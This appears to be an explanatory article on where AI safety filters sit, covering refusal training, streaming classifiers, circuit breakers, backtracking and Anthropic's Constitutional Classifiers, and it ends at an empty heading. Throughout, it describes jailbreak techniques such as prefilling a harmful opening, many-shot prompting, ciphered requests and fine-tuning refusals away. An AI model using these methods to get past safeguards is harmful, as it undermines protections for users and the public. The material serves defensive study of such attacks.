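# Safety filters for AI models: refusal training inside the model or screening of the streamed answer

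## How an answer is written, streamed and checked

A safety filter keeps an AI model's harmful answers from reaching users. Companies that offer chatbots build these filters in two main ways. They can train the language model itself to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training, or they can run a separate program that checks the text going into the model or coming out of it. If that program is itself a model that classifies text as allowed or harmful, it is called a guard model. Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a separate program that checks the answer has to work on unfinished text. If chatbots showed only finished answers, the choice between the two methods would depend mostly on accuracy and cost.

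### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For the Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. It produces no finished draft in advance, so a filter cannot check a sentence before the model has written it.

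Streaming means sending those tokens out as they are generated. By default, OpenAI's API generates the entire answer before sending it, but a developer can switch streaming on. In an example from the company's guide, a one-line joke arrives in twelve fragments, the first three being "Why", "don't" and "scientists".

Products stream answers because users dislike waiting. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs twelve seconds for a 600-token answer, but streaming lets the user start reading almost at once. The usual measure of this initial wait is time to first token, which SemiAnalysis' *Time to first token* defines as the delay between submitting a request and receiving the first generated token. It includes time in the queue and time to process the prompt, so long prompts raise it. Users take it as the speed of the whole system, even if the rest of the answer comes quickly. A filter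 that releases nothing until it has read the complete answer removes the benefit of streaming, because the user in this example again waits twelve seconds, plus however long the filter takes.

### Five places for a filter

In an invented example, a publisher runs a chatbot for readers of a detective novel and forbids it to reveal that the gardener is the murderer. Real rules cover subjects such as weapons and malware, but they are enforced in the same way. A reader on chapter nine asks the chatbot why the gardener lied about the rake.

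The first possible checkpoint is **the prompt**. A filter here reads the complete request before the model writes anything, so a blocked request produces no harmful text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a paper on streaming filters, describes input moderation as work on fully observed text, while a filter on streamed output must decide on fragments. But a prompt filter can't see the answer. The question about the rake looks innocent, and whether the reply spoils the book depends on what the model writes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), a report on an openly released guard model, lists more serious examples: a conversation that escalates slowly, a role-play that drifts, and an instruction planted in a web page that the model reads on the user's behalf. A prompt filter also prevents nothing when it blocks a request the model would have refused anyway, as might happen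 when a reader asks outright for the murderer's name.

The next place for a safeguard is **the model's weights**, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Refusal training changes them so that the model itself declines. This safeguard draws on the whole conversation, works throughout the writing, and adds no separate step to delay the text. However, it provides no second check. If training did not prepare the model for the question about the rake, the model writes the spoiler. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the text then goes straight to the user. A model can also begin with a refusal and then supply the forbidden content. A business that rents a model over the internet usually cannot retrain it, so this safeguard is usually controlled by the company that built the model.

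While computing each token, the model produces **internal activations**, long lists of numbers that encode information about the text it is processing. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the words. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) lists one such system, SIREN, among current streaming safeguards. In the novel example, the activations might indicate the gardener's guilt before the word "murderer" appears. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, and a developer has to fit the probe to that particular model, whereas a filter that reads text can be used with any model. A probe also can't use later sentences, because the model has not computed them yet.

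The fourth place is **the stream**, where a classifier reads the answer as it grows, often together with the prompt, and can stop it midway. HaloGuard, for instance, estimates at every token the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. Designers have to choose how often to check. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a range of schedules from checking after every token to checking once at the end, and itself checks after each sentence. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), Amazon's cloud service checks every 50 characters (about 14 tokens at Claude's average number of characters per token) unless the developer sets a different interval. A streaming classifier has to judge a partial answer without seeing the rest. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that opens with what one would first need to synthesise a compound, which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview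 or a working procedure.

The last thing a filter can check is **the finished answer**. At this point it can read the prompt and the whole reply, which is more text than any earlier filter has, but it cannot intervene before the model has stopped writing. If the product streamed the text, the filter's result arrives after the user has read it. For example, a developer who requests OpenAI's moderation scores with a streamed answer gets them only once the full output is available. Late checks are still useful for audits, for spotting accounts that keep producing violations, and for any product that does not stream.

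### Jailbreaks, false positives and leakage

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. If the novel's chatbot refuses to name the murderer when asked directly, a reader might try to get the name by asking it to write the local newspaper's front page for the day after the last chapter.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain a forbidden answer, as judged by a stated grading rule. If 200 readers try the newspaper trick and 10 of them get the name, the rate is 5%. If the grader also counts 6 front pages that mention only an arrest in the greenhouse, the rate is 8%. The chatbot is the same in both cases, so comparing two published rates means little without checking how each team graded.

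A false positive is a harmless request or answer that a safeguard blocks. Lenin and colleagues found that guard models flagged "coke" when it meant the drink, "shoot" when it meant photography, and the phrase "kill the lights". OpenAI warns developers that its moderation model may flag even a refusal if it discusses the harmful subject, and advises them to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic blocking decisions.

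Leakage is harmful text that reaches the user before the filter stops the answer. It starts at the harm onset, the first token at which the answer contains harmful content. Suppose a filter meant to block spoilers cuts off a chatbot's answer after "It was the gardener, because he". The leak begins at "gardener" and is three words long. The number of leaked tokens is only a rough guide to damage, because these three words reveal the whole spoiler, while three words from a forty-step procedure would be of little use.

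### Why text cannot be called back

A chat window can delete a passage from the screen, but the reader may already have read, copied or photographed it. The problem is worse when a program receives the answer. According to OpenAI's guide, streaming lets a program start printing or processing an answer before the model has finished it, so the program may have spoken the opening sentence aloud or passed it to another system before a filter flags it.

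Amazon lets developers choose between two modes for filtering a streamed answer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that the default mode holds each chunk of text until the filter has scanned it, which delays the answer somewhat. The other mode sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. If the filter finds a problem, it blocks the chunks that follow but does not retract those already sent. This mode also cannot mask sensitive information, presumably because details such as a phone number can't be masked once they have left the server.

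Buffering means holding text back until a filter has cleared it. A provider that buffers nothing can still reduce leakage by stopping answers earlier, on less evidence, but it will then cut off some that would have stayed harmless. Lenin and colleagues count these premature stops, and stops that come only after the user has seen unsafe text, as two errors that streaming adds to a filter's ordinary ones. Changing the filter's threshold mostly reduces one error while increasing the other. A better classifier can reduce both, but it must still judge each answer before the model has finished writing it.

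### History: moderation endpoints and the first guard models

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, August 2022) described the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a web service that scores text sent by a developer's program for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. Harmful prompts were hard to collect because they were rare. Self-harm, for example, appeared in 0.04% of sampled user prompts. The team therefore used its latest classifier to select text from real traffic that was probably harmful or that it was unsure about, and had people label it. This method found up to 22 times more undesired examples.

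In December 2023, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta argued in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation tools suited chatbots poorly because they enforced fixed policies and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a model replies. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters, using data from a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, to answer "safe" or "unsafe" under a written list of categories that developers could change. Meta released the weights. Llama Guard judged only completed answers, as did many of the open guard models that came after it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 included one that scored each token as the model produced it.

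### Four positions

Developers disagree about where the main safeguard should sit. Some would rely mainly on training the model to refuse. Others prefer a separate classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. A third group would keep all text on the server until a filter has cleared it, and thinks users should accept the delay. A fourth would place the filter inside the model's computation, as a probe on its activations.

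Hardly any large provider relies on refusal training or screening alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth", in which safeguards at several stages limit the damage when one fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses the same term for the company's mix of model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both prompts and completions through a set of classifiers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three kinds of refusal that a developer using Claude can meet: an error code when the input fails a validation check, an ordinary reply in which the model declines, and a stream that a classifier stops partway. In the documentation's example of a stopped stream, the user receives only "Hello..".

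The dispute is therefore over which layer a provider should rely on most to catch what the others miss, and how much delay, computation and wrongful blocking it should accept in return.

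## The case for training the model to refuse

Supporters of refusal training argue that a model that declines in its first sentence never writes the harmful text, so nothing can leak, and no separate check slows the stream. The provider also runs one model instead of two. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls input and output filters cumbersome and resource-intensive, and adds that attackers can often get past them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) objects that even strong guard models are so slow that they flag an answer only after the model has finished it. That objection applies much less to classifiers built to score a stream than to guard models that read complete answers.

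Training can also shape what goes into an answer, whereas a filter can usually only pass the answer or stop it. For example, if a reader on chapter nine asks a novel's chatbot why the gardener lied about the rake, a well-trained chatbot could discuss the clues in the first nine chapters and leave out the murder. A filter that caught a spoiler in the reply would cut it off mid-sentence.

Another argument for refusal training is that it is part of the weights, so it comes with every copy of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, that people download. The developer can't screen the text from these copies because it never passes through the developer's servers. Whoever runs the model decides whether to install a guard model next to it.

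### Demonstrations and preferences

A language model that has only been pre-trained to predict text usually complies with harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Gemma-7B and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The pre-trained version gave harmful answers to 85.4% of the instructions, while the version Google had trained for safety did so for 2.1%.

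Developers usually train a model to refuse in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect harmful prompts and pair each with a suitable refusal. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the refusal, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In preference training, they use pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. It compares the language model with a frozen copy of its starting point and adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

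OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. The model has to work out the rules from many labelled examples, because nobody shows it the rules. It also has to respond at once, even in borderline cases.

### Teaching the model the policy

OpenAI's remedy was to teach the text of its safety policy to its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They put the relevant part of the policy in front of a prompt, let the model write its reasoning and answer, and then delete the policy from the record. A reward model with access to the policy filters out the poor results, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest, so people do not have to write any of the refusals. Because the reasoning still refers to the deleted policy, the model learns to recall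 the rules without being shown them. The developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher and asks how to pay without the police being able to trace it. The o1 model decodes the request in its chain of thought, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and declines. OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. But o1 was also newer and had stronger reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The method also loses some of the speed that supporters of refusal training value, because the user waits while the model reasons.

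Small models seem to benefit less. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used the written reasoning of seven teacher models to train six students with at most 14 billion parameters. The students kept some of the unsafe behaviour they had before this training. Whether they refused also depended partly on chance. For many of the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on one try, more than half of eight further answers were safe. The researchers then generated eight answers to each prompt and picked the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. However, a provider using this method can't stream the answer as it is generated, because all eight must be finished before one is chosen.

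### Safe-completions

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. That works badly for dual-use questions, which can have innocent or dangerous purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display and may be planning a party or building explosives. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 a more technical question of this kind in two wordings. The model gave full specifications when the wording was neutral and refused outright when it sounded suspicious, although both prompts asked for the same information.

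Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, evaluates the answer instead of the user. It builds on deliberative alignment but also lets the model give general guidance without operational detail, rather than only answer fully or decline. When the model declines, it should give a brief reason and suggest something safer.

The larger change is in the reinforcement learning stage. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores. A detailed recipe that scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety earns nothing. A curt refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness earns 0.1, while an equally safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6. The model therefore earns the most when it helps as much as the policy allows. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match.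 Under the old version, the model was to refuse any prompt that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new version, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a question about how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair both resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the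 same on other prompts. It also raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than a point on a four-point scale. However, a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale by definition, so a model that explains its refusals was bound to score higher.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provide a better check. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The clearest gain from the method itself is therefore in helpfulness, with no loss of safety.

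The mistakes that safe-completion models made were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

For a streamed answer, though, safe-completions lose part of the original advantage of refusals. A model that refuses does so in the first few words, but one that gives a partial answer may have to stay within the policy for several hundred tokens on a sensitive subject. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the refusal and steers the rest of the response towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

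### Shallow alignment

The main objection to refusal training is that it has little influence on later tokens in an answer. Qi and colleagues showed this by comparing models before and after safety training. They had a jailbroken model write a harmful answer to each of 330 instructions. At each position along the answer, they gave both versions of a model the instruction and the harmful answer up to that point, and recorded the probability each assigned to every possible next token.

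They measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two versions' probabilities for each token, weighted by the safety-trained version's probabilities. It is zero when the predictions are identical. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the original would have.

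A model can pass safety tests even if training has changed only the first token of its answers. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Training can reduce this product to zero by making the first token impossible, even if the rest would still be certain to follow. The model then appears safe until something gets it past the first token.

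Qi and colleagues confirmed that the opening of an answer affects whether the rest is harmful. When they made the original Llama model, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained version, it produced harmful text 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, whose refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

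Part of the cause is the training data. People who write demonstrations do not start to comply and then refuse, so the model is never trained on a recovery. During RLHF, the model soon learns to refuse from the first word and rarely writes a harmful continuation that the reward model could penalize.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how models learn. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. Even a model without safety training predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well after "I cannot", so training on those later tokens changes it little. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction, which controls how far training can move it, is smaller than a constant times √(2ε), so the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes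 certain. Real models are less certain than the proof assumes, with probabilities of around 0.5 for later tokens, so the proof explains why learning slows on those tokens but not why it would stop.

This matters for an answer that starts harmlessly. The novel's chatbot might write two paragraphs about the gardener's tools and then explain how the blood got on the rake. Training that acts mainly on the opening words may have little effect by then. Qi's team did not test this case directly, because their answers were harmful from the start. Lyu and colleagues came closer by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal. Models could continue from the harmful passage even after a long refusal. Ordinary chat users can't insert text into a model's answer, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can, and some companies have allowed it through their APIs. Many jailbreaks have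 a similar effect by getting the model to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is".

### Training a model to recover

Defenders of refusal training reply that developers can fix this with better training. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples that combined a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model had to switch to the refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a 40-token harmful opening 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

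The protection weakens as a harmful answer gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues gave a Gemma model with this kind of training 500 tokens of a harmful answer, and it refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but the ordinary Gemma model refused in at most 1.3%.

Researchers have since tried to extend the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses staged training and measures how much it suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Safety training had made a typical token between positions 20 and 100 about 27 times less likely, and the staged version made it about 8,000 times less likely (average suppression of 3.3 and 9.0 on a logarithmic scale). Lyu and colleagues insert harmful passages at several random points in a refusal, pick the point the model currently handles worst, and train the model to recover from there.

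*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model write an assessment and a decision before its reply. The effect of training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision, so an attacker gains less by forcing the first few words. The reply still depends heavily on the decision, and became safer or less safe to match when the researchers overwrote it, although training had also made the reply itself more resistant.

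Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found a way to restore refusals partway through an answer without retraining the model. A chat model receives a fixed marker at the start of each of its turns, and refusal training teaches it to associate that marker strongly with refusing. Their system copies the unfinished answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, adds the marker to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer and shows the user the refusal. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. But harmful text can still reach the user between checks. The method is also more like a streaming classifier than refusal training, except that the guarded model does the classifying.

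Refusal training has improved in commercial models. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. The company has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

### Circuit breakers

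Zou and colleagues developed the circuit breaker, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations when the model begins to produce harmful text. The developer builds it into the model's weights, unlike an activation probe, which is a separate classifier.

The training uses one set of harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. For each text, the developer compares the activations of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original model. On the harmful set, training reduces their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, until it reaches zero. On the ordinary set, training keeps the activations as close to the original model's as possible. After training, a prompt that would have made the original model give a harmful answer tends to produce incoherent text instead. The developer does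 not need to anticipate the prompt, because the method acts on the computation that produces the answer.

Average attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks. When the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, hardly changed.

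Circuit breakers did less well in a later comparison on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, injected harmful content after a harmless beginning. These attacks succeeded 13% to 18% of the time against models with circuit breakers, compared with 68% to 81% against models with ordinary instruction training. On plain harmful requests, circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate only from 24–28% to 17–21%.

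Circuit breakers suit streaming because they act as the harmful text begins, without waiting for a check of what the model has already written. But the user sees the answer turn into nonsense, which is worse than a polite refusal if the request was harmless.

### Backtracking and the streamed answer

Backtracking lets the model discard what it has written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a reset token to the vocabulary of two models. They trained each model on partial unsafe answers followed by the reset token and a safe reply, but did not train it to produce the unsafe part. Preference training then encouraged resets after unsafe text and discouraged them after safe text. Once the answer is complete, the server deletes the reset token and everything before it, then returns the rest.

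On 1,033 harmful prompts, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B fell from 5.2% to 1.5%. When an attacker supplied the opening words, the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. An automated attack that rewrites hand-made jailbreak prompts still succeeded 37% of the time, possibly because its long prompts were unlike anything in the training data.

These results count only the text that remains after deletion. If the server streams the answer, the user has already read what the model discards. A reset after the single word "Sure", as in one of the paper's examples, does no harm, but a reset after a paragraph of working instructions leaves the user with those instructions. To prevent this, the server would have to hold back the complete answer, because a reset can come at any point. Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured an average delay of about one second before the first useful token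 on their safety tests, which is the time spent on text that the model later discards. Waiting for the end of every answer would take much longer.

Later designs delete less of the answer. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that a full reset can discard pages of good text because of one toxic phrase. Sel and colleagues therefore train the model to issue a command that deletes a stated number of tokens, then continue from the last safe point. In reinforcement learning, a safe answer or a successful correction earns 1 point, an unnecessary deletion loses half a point, and an uncorrected violation loses a full point. Attack success was 1% to 2% on plain harmful requests and 3% to 7% on attacks that began harmlessly. When the researchers blocked the deletion command, the rate on plain requests rose from 1% to 18%, so the model was relying heavily on the command.

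To work with streaming, backtracking needs only a small buffer of recent tokens. *CARE* (2025) uses a similar buffer, with a guard model that decides when to go back. At 50 tokens a second, a 100-token buffer delays the text by two seconds, and it keeps harmful text from the user only if the system deletes that text within 100 tokens of where the harm begins. Backtracking on a streamed answer is thus partly a form of buffering, even when the model itself decides when to go back.

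### Fine-tuning and open weights

The second objection is that further training can weaken refusals. Businesses often fine-tune a model on their own data, and an attacker can do the same with harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that a small number of harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to its weights. Fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of the answers most, which is also where refusal training had had most of its effect.

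Harmless data can cause damage too, though less predictably. After fine-tuning on a set of dialogue summaries, the Llama model's rate rose to 23.4%, while a Gemma model's rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Qi's team reduced the problem by penalising changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens. With this constraint, the Llama model's rate was 3.2% after the same summary training and 4.6% after training on harmful examples. The model still learned to summarise almost as well.

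A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose such a constraint because it controls the training. It cannot control how people train weights they have downloaded, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues describe protecting open-weight models from malicious fine-tuning as an open problem. This limits the argument that refusals are distributed with the weights. They do reach every user who runs the model as published, including those who would never install a guard model. But someone determined to misuse the model can train the refusals away, or simply write the first words of the answer for it.

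## The case for a separate classifier that reads the answer as it is written

Refusal training has much less influence once a jailbreak gets a model through the first few words of its answer without refusing. A streaming classifier is separate from the model and reads the answer as it is written. It can stop the answer at the fortieth token as easily as at the first, so its supporters rely on it to catch harmful answers that the training misses.

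Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in detail. Two classifiers guard a Claude model against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had first tried to strengthen the model itself by fine-tuning it on successful attacks, but in these preliminary experiments the improvement did not generalise reliably. For example, what the model learned from attacks in ordinary text did not always carry over to code.

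Newer training does better on unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in the company's jailbreak tests came from an attacking program that had supplied none of the training data. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts overall, so it must have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar ones. But some attacks still succeed, and the case for a separate classifier now rests more on those than on any general failure of training.

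### A model with one job

A chatbot has to write poems, fix code and explain tax forms, and any change to its weights can affect all of these. When Qi's team taught Llama to recover from harmful openings, its score for general helpfulness fell slightly. A classifier produces only a score, so retraining it cannot make the chatbot's prose or code worse, although it can make the system block more answers than it should. The provider can also change the score at which the classifier stops an answer, which requires no training.

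A separate classifier also makes the attacker's task harder. A user can argue with the chatbot, flatter it or give it a role to play. If the classifier reads only the output, the user can influence it only through what the chatbot writes. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. The classifier doesn't see those dialogues, and the resulting answer still looks harmful. To succeed, the attacker must get the model to write a useful answer that also appears harmless.

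Anthropic was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to nearly every question along the way, and could not tell when an answer was wrong. One leaked answer would be of limited use to such a person, but a method that worked every time would be equivalent to having a model without safeguards. A classifier built to stop universal jailbreaks can therefore succeed even if it misses an occasional answer, as long as no single strategy consistently defeats it.

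### From written rules to training data

The system is named after its constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describe forbidden and permitted content. The constitution for chemical weapons covers chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled substances. It forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponizing them, and with evading export controls and suppliers' checks.

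The permitted list is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, fireworks and soap, and school laboratory procedures. Some entries share vocabulary with the rules for forbidden content, such as "increasing concentration when working" and "developing release systems for a computer program", presumably so that the classifier learns not to rely on individual words alone. The list also includes counterfeiting money, writing ransomware and planning an assassination. These are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, so this classifier should let them pass and leave them to other safeguards.

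Anthropic's researchers turn the rules into training data with a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It writes questions for each category and then both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise enter the training data as examples of harmful text. The researchers then augment the data by making altered copies of each example that keep its meaning. They translate the text, paraphrase it, change the developer's instructions to the model, apply known jailbreaks, and combine these methods. For example, combining five languages, four paraphrases and ten jailbreaks would produce 200 versions of one question.

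They also give the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and ask it to invent new ones, including attacks that run over several messages. To reduce wrongful blocks, they add harmless conversations collected from contractors. More data and more kinds of augmentation made the classifiers harder to evade, but the researchers warn that training on poor attacks can make a classifier worse. They recommend checking that each generated jailbreak works on a helpful-only model.

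Training classifiers on synthetic conversations generated from written rules makes updates quick. When Anthropic's researchers noticed a weakness, they could adapt the classifiers without the manual data collection that OpenAI's moderation team had done in 2022. They also replaced their first system's constitution with one for chemical weapons and trained new classifiers on it. A provider still has to think of a category before it can write a rule for it, and synthetic conversations may differ from what real users write.

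### Two classifiers

The input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. It is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to take the prompt inside a template describing the task and output its classification as the next token. Its training also covers prompts that set up a code between the user and the model. Without that training, a user could get an answer that only someone who had read the prompt would understand.

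The output classifier reads the answer without the prompt. It is also a fine-tuned language model, but with a value head, a small component that turns the model's activations at each token into a single number. A function then converts that number into a probability. If the probability at any token exceeds a threshold, the server stops the stream.

The value head makes frequent checks practical. An ordinary guard model that reread the whole answer after each token would process 180,300 tokens for a 600-token answer (1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 600). The output classifier keeps its earlier computations in memory, so it processes each token only once, for a total of 600.

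Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed to act as a classifier, an approach that takes fewer resources to develop. They tested Sonnet with instructions alone, with 32 examples, and with written reasoning before the verdict. The fine-tuned classifiers resisted attacks best and added the least computation, partly because specialised training let the researchers use the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The written reasoning added about 230 to 250 tokens to each check, which would also make it harder for a classifier to keep up with a streamed answer.

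### Training on unfinished answers

The output classifier learns from complete answers. Each has a label y, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 if it is not. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises this loss:

L = λ · N + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, …, T

Here pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after the first t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty for poor estimates. It equals −ln pₜ if the answer is harmful and −ln(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless. An estimate of 0.9 therefore gives a penalty of 0.11 for a harmful answer and 2.30 for a harmless one. N is the usual loss for predicting the next token of text, and λ is its weight. The researchers include N as regularisation, to keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

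In training, every prefix gets the label of the complete answer, even if the prefix itself is harmless, so the classifier learns to predict whether an answer will become harmful. Suppose 100 training answers begin with the same sentence and 30 of them become harmful. The classifier minimizes its penalty for that sentence by scoring it 0.3. A filter that stops answers at a score of 0.6 would let the answer continue unless later text gave stronger evidence of harm.

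The simplest choice for pₜ is the direct score, the value head's probability at token t. But this does not quite match how the system uses the classifier, because the server stops an answer once any score exceeds the threshold, and a lower score for a later token cannot reverse the decision. Whether the answer has been stopped by token t therefore depends on the highest score so far, called the cumulative maximum.

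Suppose a reader asks the detective novel's chatbot what the gardener did with the rake, and the model begins a harmless reply with "The gardener killed only weeds". In this invented example, each word is one token and the threshold is 0.60.

| Token | Direct score | Cumulative maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| gardener | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| killed | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| only | 0.40 | 0.70 |
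| weeds | 0.10 | 0.70 |

A classifier that judged only the finished sentence would give it a score of 0.10 and allow it. The streaming classifier stops the sentence at "killed", before the reader sees the part about weeds.

Training on the direct scores gives this mistake too little weight. The five penalties add up to 2.23, and the score of 0.70 at "killed" accounts for 1.20 of that, or 54%. With the cumulative maximum, the same score also counts at "only" and "weeds", which raises the total to 4.02 and the mistake's share to 90%. Training therefore mainly lowers the score that would have cut off a harmless answer.

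If the five scores had come from a harmful answer, stopping at "killed" would have been correct. Training on direct scores would still penalise the classifier heavily for the 0.40 and 0.10 that followed, although the server would already have stopped the answer. Training on the cumulative maximum avoids this because the maximum stays at 0.70.

The drawback is that the maximum passes all its corrections to one token. In the example, the penalties at "killed", "only" and "weeds" all adjust the score at "killed", and the other two scores receive no correction. Early in training, the highest score may be more or less arbitrary, which can make learning unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore change gradually from one measure to the other:

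pₜ = (1 − ω) · direct score + ω · cumulative maximum

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, the estimate at "weeds" is halfway between 0.10 and 0.70, or 0.40. At first every token contributes to learning, and by the end the classifier trains on the quantity used to decide whether to stop the answer.

After training, the researchers tried different pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within fixed limits on wrongful blocks.

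### What the classifiers cost

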